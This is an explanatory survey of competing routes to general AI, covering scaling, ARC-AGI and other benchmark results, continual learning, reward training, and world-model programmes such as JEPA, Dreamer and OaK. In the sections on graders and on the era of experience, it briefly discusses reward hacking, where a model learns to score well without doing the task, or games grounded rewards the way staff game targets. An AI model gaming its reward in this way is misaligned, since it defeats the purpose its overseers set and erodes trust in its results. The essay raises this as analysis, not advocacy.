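Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, based his argument for scaling on the history of AI rather than on fitted curves. His short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that over seventy years, general methods that can exploit more computation repeatedly beat methods that build in human knowledge of the task. Chess programs that searched deeply beat programs full of grandmasters' knowledge, and statistical speech recognition beat systems based on hand-written phonetics. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but it tends to stop producing improvements, while computation keeps getting cheaper. He wrote that two methods, search and learning, seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

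Cyc and the ARC contest both fit the pattern. The winning ARC program of 2020 searched by brute force through combinations of operations hand-written for the puzzles, and it solved about 20% of the private set. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this approach dominated for the next three years. In 2024, neural networks that trained briefly on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5%. General-purpose LLMs now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

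The lesson clearly favours learned weights over hand-written rules, though not as clearly LLMs over other learning systems. Text prediction uses enormous computation, as Sutton recommends, but to absorb what people have already worked out and written down. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that LLMs were the right path and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Training by reward has since moved LLMs some way in that direction, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts.

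Whichever version of the LLM recipe is used, the argument also compares methods only with one another. It therefore gives a reason to expect the general method to outperform the others, but not to expect it to reach general intelligence. Its examples were also chosen after they had succeeded. Evolutionary search is general and can use unlimited computation too, yet it has produced nothing comparable so far. Chollet accepts much of the same history. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he attributes the breakthroughs of the 2010s largely to falling computing costs, but argues that simply enlarging models has reached its limits and has blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence.

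### Test results at the end of 2026

Benchmarks from late 2026 show no sign that LLMs have stopped improving. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which had come out ten weeks earlier. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gain was roughly double the usual pace. Scores also rose on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

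These figures are good evidence for the recipe as a whole but weaker evidence for larger networks in particular. Developers rarely publish their parameter and token counts, so outsiders can't separate the effect of size from that of reward training or longer reasoning. It is also unknown what score on such an index would amount to general intelligence.

ARC-AGI is more informative on that question because its designers tried to make stored knowledge useless. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, such as keeping the largest shape and giving it the colour of the dot in the corner. People take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2, where rules combine or apply in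 sequence. ARC-AGI-3 uses games on a 64-by-64 grid that also test exploration, choosing goals and planning, and players score higher for taking fewer actions.

ARC Prize and Faisal give these results for three leading models:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, preserved reasoning | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
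| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

A model can do well on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and still do poorly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores only slightly higher on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but scores 72.4% on the games, though the two models may not have used the same harness.

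A sceptic can reply that the developers trained for the test, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence of this. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on ARC puzzles, it used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colour code. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them, so that a "new" puzzle closely resembles those the model has already seen. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to ARC's specific logic.

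The objection is strong for the puzzles and weaker for the games. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 rejected pairs of games that were too alike, as measured by the length of the shortest program that could solve both, and they mostly avoided mechanics found in existing video games. A developer could still train on home-made games in the same format. That seems unlikely to explain everything, since the designers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. In spring 2026 they wrote that highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovation was still well out of reach. By September, ARC Prize was reporting that GPT-6 Astra, with preserved reasoning, needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person. This result shows efficiency, but innovation has yet to be tested. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas rather than the application of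 known ones.

### No learning after release

Developers normally stop adjusting an LLM's weights before they release it, so an agent built on it keeps only what its harness saves. A person in a new job, by contrast, may keep improving for years. If developers continue training the LLM, it can lose old skills, because the new training changes some of the weights that store them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

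Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AGI, believes that no change to the later stages of training can turn an LLM into a real continual learner. In the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader replied that the obstacle is probably economic. A developer that releases a new model every couple of months has little reason to let the old one keep learning, and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with the next version. Another reader said that continual learning is worthless if it is too slow. If the system learned a hundred times more slowly than people do, a task that a colleague picks up after five or ten demonstrations would take 500 to 1,000. These are blog comments, not research, but the economic explanation at least fits the way companies sell LLMs.

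The best technical reply is that a model can do much of its learning through written memory. Frieder's agents save reusable scripts as well as rules, so they can run procedures they developed in earlier sessions. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for the best paper in ARC Prize 2026 with a system that lets a model use code to search a complete record of what it saw and did. Weights can also change during use. NVIDIA's winning entry in the 2025 contest trained a network of 4 billion parameters a little further on the test puzzles' own examples before it answered, and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

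All of this happened in contests that last hours, so it doesn't show that an agent can keep getting better at one job over a year, as an apprentice does. A year of notes might be too long to search well or too crude to pass on a skill. The objection therefore stands, though in a narrower form than in 2025. Retraining is a slow substitute for learning on the job. Each new version can learn from data collected since the last one, but that doesn't help an employer who needs a system to learn the firm's own procedures within days.

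### The appetite for data

By a common estimate, a child has heard about 100 million words by age thirteen. Chinchilla, a small model by current standards, trained on about 14,000 times as many tokens. Critics take this gap as a sign that the learning algorithm itself is missing something.

One reply is that the comparison ignores evolution, which prepared the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years. This is partly right, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store the contents of a library, so evolution must have supplied mostly a good way of learning. A better reply is to count the data used in the original training separately from the data needed to learn something afterwards. GPT-6 Astra was trained on an immense amount of text, but then learned unfamiliar games from less experience than people needed. For most practical purposes the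 later amount matters more, because the original training is done only once.

Researchers have also tested how far neural networks can get with very little data. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters, one ten-thousandth as many as Chinchilla. It repeatedly revises a draft answer, and it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another entry, CompressARC, trained only on the puzzle it had to solve and scored between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned from about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card. In 2026, a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

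So networks that learn by small weight changes do not always need trillions of tokens. But the networks above can only solve ARC puzzles, and they do so much worse than an LLM. Nobody has yet shown that their methods carry over to language, medicine or law. Vakde calls data efficiency the most important problem in AI and is looking for ideas beyond current deep learning to solve it.

How much the need for so much data counts against scaling depends on the definition of AGI. If general intelligence means doing most paid work, inefficient learning only makes training more expensive, except in fields such as rare diseases, where the data don't exist. Under Chollet's definition, which equates intelligence with efficient learning, a system that needs most of the world's text to get started has a serious fault, however well it performs later.

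### Mistakes on easy questions

LLMs that solve research problems in mathematics still sometimes miscount the mugs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how often they make such simple mistakes, using 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, which differ in details such as names or layout. The paper uses six runs of each question to estimate both the chance of a correct answer on a single try and the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row, four for each variant in a group.

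| Model | Single try | Sixteen in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by under seven points on a single try, but by 29 points when all sixteen answers to a question must be right. The gap grows partly because small error rates compound. If Astra's errors fell at random, its 97.8% accuracy per answer would give it only about a 70% chance of getting sixteen in a row right (0.978^16). Astra does better than that because most of its errors come from a few questions that it almost always gets wrong. Even with four tries at a question, its chance of at least one success is only 97.9%. Running Astra again would therefore hardly help, though a user who knew which questions it tends to fail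 could work around them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it got right on only some runs.

The gap between people and models is smaller than the exam's title suggests. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed in spring or summer 2026, and only groups in which at least three out of four people had solved the original question. This selection favours people over models, but individual people still answered only 90.8% of those original questions correctly. Nobody asked them the same question sixteen times, so we don't know how consistent their answers would be. On a single try, the best LLM is probably at least as reliable on easy questions as an individual person working without tools.

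The models and people make different kinds of mistakes. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, mostly by miscounting or misjudging a position or direction. People did best on vision in an earlier, larger set of candidate questions. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the famous version of a riddle and missed the altered detail. People make this kind of mistake too. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

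Defenders of scaling can point to the speed of improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 got sixteen in a row right on 49.7% of groups, and its successor reached 73.7% about ten weeks later. Longer reasoning also helps, but how much depends heavily on the type of question. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Reasoning longer does little to help a model that has misread the picture, so better vision will have to come from training or from tools, such as one that enlarges part of an image.

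The exam covers single questions, but in a long task one mistake can ruin the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 200 steps without error only 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 82% of the time. Agents can do better than this if they notice and fix their mistakes, so the ability to check work may matter more than reducing the error rate further.

### The supply of text and of graders

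Developers may also run out of text to train on. Under the Chinchilla rule, every hundredfold increase in computation requires ten times as much data. Starting from 1.4 trillion tokens, two such increases would require 140 trillion, and a third would require 1,400 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text or add images and video, but scaling on new human text alone has a foreseeable limit.

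Training by reward largely avoids the limit, because the model produces its own training material and a program grades it. Mathematics suits this method especially well, since a proof checker can do the grading. This probably helps explain why the most spectacular results are in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in 2026.

Graders, rather than text, then become the scarce resource. *ARC-AGI-3* states two conditions for automating a field with reasoning models: the underlying model must already know enough about the field, and the field must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The paper contrasts this with human reasoning, which is not tied to particular subjects in the same way. If the two conditions hold strictly, scaling would produce superhuman mathematicians and programmers long before it produced a competent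 head teacher, because no program can check within an hour whether a decision about a difficult pupil was right.

But these conditions may be less strict than they appear. Developers can use a second model as the grader, though the first may then learn to score well without doing the task well. Reasoning skills learned in mathematics may also transfer to other subjects. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence of transfer, though the games, like proofs, have definite right answers. Apart from continual learning, the case for scaling now depends most on how well reward training works where no exact grader exists. It is also uncertain whether a general intelligence needs experience of the physical world, and whether AI systems that help with AI research will remove these obstacles before human researchers have to solve them themselves.

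### How much the transformer has already changed

Scaling does not require the network design to stay the same, and the design has changed. The main reason to change it is the amount of computation needed for attention, which compares every position in a text with all the earlier ones. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at a time, which takes about 2 million comparisons. A million tokens would take about 500 billion.

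Sparse attention reduces computation by comparing each position with only some of the earlier ones. Recurrent layers replace these comparisons with a fixed-size summary that they update at every token, so doubling the length of the text only doubles the computation. But a fixed-size summary can't keep every detail of a long text, and it may lose a phone number that the user asks for 300 pages later. Hybrid designs therefore use mostly recurrent layers and keep a few attention layers for exact recall.

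Gwern, a writer who catalogued dozens of such proposals, concluded in mid-2023 that none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches, but that conclusion is now out of date. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses a recurrent design in three of every four layers. Frieder's contest system of December 2026 runs on a later model from the same family, which uses sparse attention and "experts", parallel sub-networks of which only a few process each token. These changes affect only the network design. The system still consists of learned weights, which developers train first on text prediction and then by reward.

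Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, publicly bet Sasha Rush of Cornell that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. With less than a month to go, Frankle looks very likely to win. On a similar question at the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 19 forecasters gave transformers a 98% chance of still leading on that date. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the bet itself, stood at only 64%, but few people trade in it and some of the doubt may be about the wording.

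The term "transformer-like" is vague. A separate market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, counts a network as a transformer if attention layers, including linear attention, pass most of the information between tokens. Many modern recurrent layers are mathematically a form of linear attention, so a hybrid with only a few ordinary attention layers could still qualify. Even under this broad definition, traders put the chance that the first AGI will be a transformer at 44%. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that a new architecture will bring as big a gain as transformers brought over the recurrent networks that preceded them. If Altman is right, the transformer would be replaced, but the LLM school might survive, because a better network could go through the same training on the same text.

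## Does general intelligence need learning from action or a model of the physical world?

A better network trained on the same text would still learn about the world mainly from what people have written. Two research programmes keep neural networks but replace text prediction as the foundation. Rich Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, want agents that learn chiefly from the results of their own actions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants networks that learn to predict how the world will change by training on video and other sensor data.

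### How an agent learns from a delayed reward

A hotel robot picks up towels at the lift, rolls along a corridor and delivers them to a room. It receives a reward of 10 for the delivery and nothing earlier, so it needs some way to learn that reaching the corridor was progress. A value function provides one. For each situation it estimates the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for a little less. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988, corrects each estimate by looking one step ahead:

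new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the value of the current situation, V(s′) is the value of the next one, and r is the reward received in moving between them. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every value start at 0. On the first trip, moving from the lift to the corridor changes nothing, because the corridor's value is still 0. The delivery then raises the corridor's value to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. On the second trip, the lift's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25 as soon as the robot enters the corridor, before it makes the second delivery. After many trips, the corridor's value settles near 10 and the lift's near 9.

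The robot therefore learns in the middle of a task. Reward training for LLMs usually scores a complete answer. This works well if the answer takes minutes, but an agent that spent three years developing a drug would get only one score, at the end.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have nearly used up the human data that could still improve a strong agent. They add that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies, so agents will have to generate their own data. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

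They also want rewards to come from the world instead of from a person's opinion. If an expert scores a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the assistant can't discover a treatment that the expert underrates. A grounded reward would use measurements taken after the user follows the advice, such as resting heart rate or hours of sleep. A second neural network would turn a request like "help me get fitter" into a mixture of such measurements, and adjust the mixture if the user was unhappy with the results.

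Silver and Sutton rightly say that the world offers plenty of measurements, but choosing among them isn't easy. For example, exam results are a grounded reward for a head teacher, who can improve them by keeping weak pupils out of the exam. Silver and Sutton expect this kind of problem and compare it to staff gaming their targets. People notice and change the targets, and users could likewise change an agent's rewards, though Silver and Sutton concede that this guarantees nothing. It also works only if the damage shows early enough to correct.

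Time also limits learning from experience. AlphaProof could attempt so many proofs because a computer can check each one quickly, but nobody can run 100 million trials that each take a school year. Silver and Sutton see a possible safety benefit in the slowness of real experience, since it may restrain AI self-improvement. That slowness is also a strong reason for experience-based agents to learn a world model, because they can practise in it without waiting for real results.

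Progress since 2025 supports half of the argument. The best results in mathematics came after developers added reward training to text prediction, as Silver and Sutton would expect. But these systems started from text, and they probably needed to. A network with random weights will practically never write a valid proof of a hard theorem, so it would earn no rewards to learn from. AlphaZero, Silver's program for chess and Go, could start from random play because a random player wins some games against another random player, but few useful tasks reward random attempts so often.

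### AIXI, the formal ideal

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined what a perfect reward-seeking agent would do in any computable world. He called it AIXI. At step k it chooses the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) { [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q) }

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step of the agent's life. The round brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The final sum covers every computer program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards up to step m. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

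AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program. It considers every program that fits its experience so far, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose as well as possible at every later step. Suppose a 100-bit program predicts that the hotel lift always works, and a 110-bit program predicts that it fails on Sundays. Until the first Sunday, the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. If the lift then fails, AIXI rules out the shorter program.

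No computer can calculate this choice exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and some run forever without producing the next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. Hutter also defined a version with limits on program length and running time, but the computation it needs doubles with every extra bit of permitted length. At 100 bits, it would have to consider about 10³⁰ programs.

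Researchers can approximate AIXI by simplifying both halves of the formula. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter, Silver and others replaced the set of all programs with a small family of statistical predictors, and the exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search. Their agent learned simple games, including a reduced Pac-Man, without being given the rules. Practical systems can borrow AIXI's division between learning to predict, with a preference for simpler explanations, and planning with those predictions. But AIXI doesn't help researchers choose a family of predictors, which is most of what the schools disagree about. AIXI measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make even the ideal AIXI indefinitely avoid exploring.

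### Sutton's OaK architecture

Sutton starts from a nearly opposite assumption, which he and his collaborator Khurram Javed explain in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents, and two equally complex agents can't fully model each other. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. On this view, an LLM whose weights no longer change has a basic defect, however much it learned beforehand.

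Sutton proposes a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, and knowledge is what the agent learns about where each option leads. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists five steps by which the agent builds these up. The hotel robot could follow them in learning to use the lift. First, its network forms a feature that is active whenever the lift doors are open. The robot then sets itself the problem of making that feature active, and learns that pressing the button and waiting will do it. Next it learns a model of the result, perhaps that the doors open within 40 seconds nine times out of ten. Finally, it plans with "call the lift" as a single step instead of thousands of motor commands. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Sutton told an audience there that agents must find such abstractions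 as they run, because the world is too big for anyone to supply them all.

All of this depends on continual learning. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a separate, learned step size for every weight. Most weights would hardly change when the agent meets a new example, so old skills should survive. Sutton would combine this with continual backpropagation, which he and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. This method keeps adding units with random weights, because a network that trains for a long time otherwise loses some of its ability to learn.

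Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", but nobody has shown that the cure works in a network the size of a leading LLM. Javed doubts that developers could apply the cure to an existing LLM, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. But they could train a new LLM with these algorithms from the start. Continual learning would then change how developers train LLMs without replacing the LLM school.

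MuZero, which Silver co-authored and DeepMind presented in 2019, learned a model and planned with it in Go, chess and Atari games. Sutton therefore overstates the case when he says that the field has no instances of this. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done it with abstractions the system discovered for itself, is easier to defend, and OaK is meant to fill that gap.

### Predicting abstractions instead of pixels

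LeCun agrees that agents need to predict and plan, but he is mainly concerned with what they should predict. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Many details in each frame are also unpredictable, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. Video generators invent plausible versions of these details, which LeCun considers wasted effort. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that the idea of a generative model "does not work in the real world".

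His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns an image or clip into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, the predictor, takes this embedding and, in versions for robots, a proposed action. It outputs a guess at the embedding of what comes next. In simplified form the loss is

L = ‖Predictor(Encoder(x), a) − Encoder(y)‖²

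where x is the present scene, a the action and y the scene that actually follows. Suppose the embedding is a single number that tracks the position of a rolling ball. If the predictor outputs 4.6 and the encoder gives 5 for the real next frame, the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The encoder has no reason to record the flickering grass behind the ball, because nothing could predict it and it would only add to the loss.

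An even easier way to reduce the loss is for the encoder to output 0 for every scene, which makes prediction perfect but the embedding useless. Researchers call this collapse. The V-JEPA models, which learn from video, avoid it by computing the target with a second copy of the encoder, which slowly follows the first instead of being trained directly. A newer method, SIGReg, prevents collapse by penalising embeddings that don't spread out in a broad, bell-shaped cloud. *Yann LeCun’s Argument* (2026), a set of notes on one of his talks, describes the aim as keeping the embedding as informative as possible.

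To plan, the robot's program encodes a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. It samples hundreds of possible actions or short sequences of actions, and the predictor estimates the embedding each would lead to. The program picks the one whose estimated embedding is closest to the goal's. The robot carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats. This method needs no reward or value function, but someone has to provide the goal.

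### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Meta released the fullest public demonstration, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025, when LeCun still worked there. The model learned from over a million hours of internet video. Its robot version then trained on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The team tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It reached a target position every time, and it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

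These figures are impressive for 62 hours of data, though they rest on ten trials per task in each laboratory. People also made the longer tasks easier by supplying pictures of the intermediate stages, first the object in the gripper and then the object near its destination. The model worked out how to get from one picture to the next but did not have to generate the stages itself. OaK aims at something close to this missing ability.

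V-JEPA models have also learned some physics from watching. Their prediction error jumps when a video shows something impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. But in 2025 Meta released a harder test of the same kind, IntPhys 2, and the video models it tried scored close to chance. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 still found current models brittle.

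The latest claim in JEPA's favour came in October 2026, when LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University reported that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size, according to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026). This is evidence against judging a model's quality by its size, but it doesn't show that the small model can use its representation to act, which LeCun's case requires.

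### Worlds that a network generates

Many other researchers do try to predict pixels. DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can explore for several minutes. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released a comparable model in September 2026. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model works on text, images, video and 3D scenes, and keeps improving with more training computation. The model is a kind of transformer, so World Labs is in effect applying the scaling recipe to 3D space.

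DeepMind's Dreamer 4 is an agent with a world model inside it, whereas Genie generates a world for someone else to act in. Dreamer 4 learned its model from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, then practised within the model, using rewards and a value function, without playing the real game. Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes thousands of actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after learning only from recordings, although it succeeded in under 1% of its games. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, says that Dreamer 4 needed no demonstrations. That is true only in a narrow sense, because its training data included many recordings of people playing.

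Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer work, told the survey's interviewers that the system learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space. The technical difference from JEPA is therefore smaller than LeCun's rhetoric suggests, and concerns whether training should check predictions against real pixels. Checking them prevents collapse and keeps small details that may matter later, such as a screw on the floor, but it takes more computation. In Meta's tests, V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan an action, while a planner using the video generator Cosmos took four minutes and did worse.

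蒋 also reports doubts that apply to both kinds of model. Balestriero says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether an abstraction has kept the information a planner will need. Hafner sees the lack of long-range prediction as the main gap, because people do not simulate a journey millisecond by millisecond. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that making world models larger will reproduce human reasoning about causes and other people's minds.

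### LeCun's claims about robots and driving

LeCun often argues from everyday skills. In February 2026, he said that no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*). In July, he added that there were still no domestic robots and no "level five" cars, which could drive anywhere a person can. He also called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data.

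The remark about LLMs is the hardest to defend. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, from 2025, added robot actions as an output of the general-purpose model Gemini 2.0. In the company's demonstrations, robots running it folded origami and packed a snack into a bag. Demonstrations show little about reliability, but at least part of what a network learns from text and images seems to help with physical work.

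Folding paper for a demonstration is much simpler than running a household, so LeCun is still right about domestic robots. In ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), the roboticist Martial Hebert explains that even picking up a mug is hard because the robot has to deal with the shape of the scene, the movement of its hand and the forces of contact all at once.

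Driving gives a more mixed picture. Waymo's cars provide over half a million rides a week and, according to the company's published analyses, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. But they only operate in selected places, so they are not level five. In December 2025 Waymo also recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses. The cars can be safer than people overall and still fail at something that people find obvious.

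The 20-hour comparison is LeCun's best argument because it concerns how fast a system learns. Waymo's safety record shows what a system can eventually do, so it doesn't rebut the argument. The comparison is a little unfair, though, since the teenager has already spent 17 years learning how objects move. A fairer test would let a network learn from general video first and then count the hours of driving practice. V-JEPA 2's 62 hours of robot data suggest that the number of hours could become quite small, but moving a cup is much easier than driving through a city.

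The self-driving industry also shows why the two programmes are hard to separate from their rivals. Developers train cars heavily in simulation. Javed objects that engineers have to build each simulator and fix it whenever it differs from the real road. He would have the agent learn its own simulator instead. Generative world models already provide some learned simulation. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3. It generates rare events, such as a tornado, that Waymo's cars could hardly practise on otherwise.

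### Money raised and results shown

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. Brown University (2026) presents this as a sign that investors are starting to accept his view that LLMs are a dead end, but investors may also back a company for a small chance of a very large return. In September 2026 one of its vice-presidents said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has explored uses in manufacturing and medicine but has not announced a product. The best-known evidence for its approach is still V-JEPA 2, which Meta funded.

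Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has even less to show. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that several veterans of DeepMind's game-playing systems have joined, and Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports a deal for advanced processors. Press coverage up to September includes no experimental results. Yet the company's goal is harder than the one in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs without pre-training. They are investors in the company, so this is a statement of its ambition.

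Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in 2026. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first published result, an algorithm called NetworkIDBD. In tests on a noisy stream of data, it learned the predictable part, while the standard training method learned the noise as well. Their eventual goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns continuously on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that with present technology the memory alone would probably need more than that. Sutton replies that a 2,000-watt version, which nobody has built either, would be enough today, because efficiency will improve a hundredfold in ten years if it doubles every 18 months.

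Javed expects systems of this kind to perform worse than LLMs before they perform better, and thinks that large companies can't accept that temporary setback. He may be right, since neural networks spent decades behind competing methods. But his prediction also means that poor results over the next few years would be weak evidence against the idea, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has failed or just needs more time.

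### Whether a learner needs a body

LeCun argues for the importance of sensory data by calculating that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. The numbers are plausible, but bytes are a poor measure of information because each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence. They do touch, move and get responses from other people, so their case counts against the importance of vision but not of action.

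In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested the role of action more directly. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except when the kittens were in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards only the walking kittens could judge depth, but the passengers caught up within days once they could move about freely. A little action may be enough if the learner has already done a lot of watching. V-JEPA 2 was trained in a similar way, on a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data.

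Action doesn't have to be physical. An LLM agent that runs a program and reads the error message is learning from the consequences of what it did, at least until the session ends. Silver and Sutton count this as experience. Prediction without such feedback can go badly wrong. In a 2024 study that 蒋 describes, a language model trained only on New York taxi directions gave sensible routes but did poorly when it had to make detours, because it had no reliable map. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra could test its ideas, and it wrote working models of unfamiliar games.

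For desk work, the evidence favours learning from consequences but gives little reason to think that a system needs a body. If AGI must also do plumbing and nursing, it will need to predict the physical world well. It is still unclear whether that ability will come from JEPA, generated video or a larger Gemini, and it may well take several of these together. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes work by LeCun and three colleagues on a model that corrects itself during planning, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. This work begins to combine the kind of world model LeCun wants with the learning during use that Sutton has long called for.

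## Can neural networks and symbolic methods be combined into a general system?

LeCun and Sutton hope to reach general intelligence by improving neural networks. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI doubt that a network will ever reason reliably by itself, so they combine it with a program that manipulates explicit symbols. Their designs differ a lot in how much knowledge people have to write down.

### Four ways to join them

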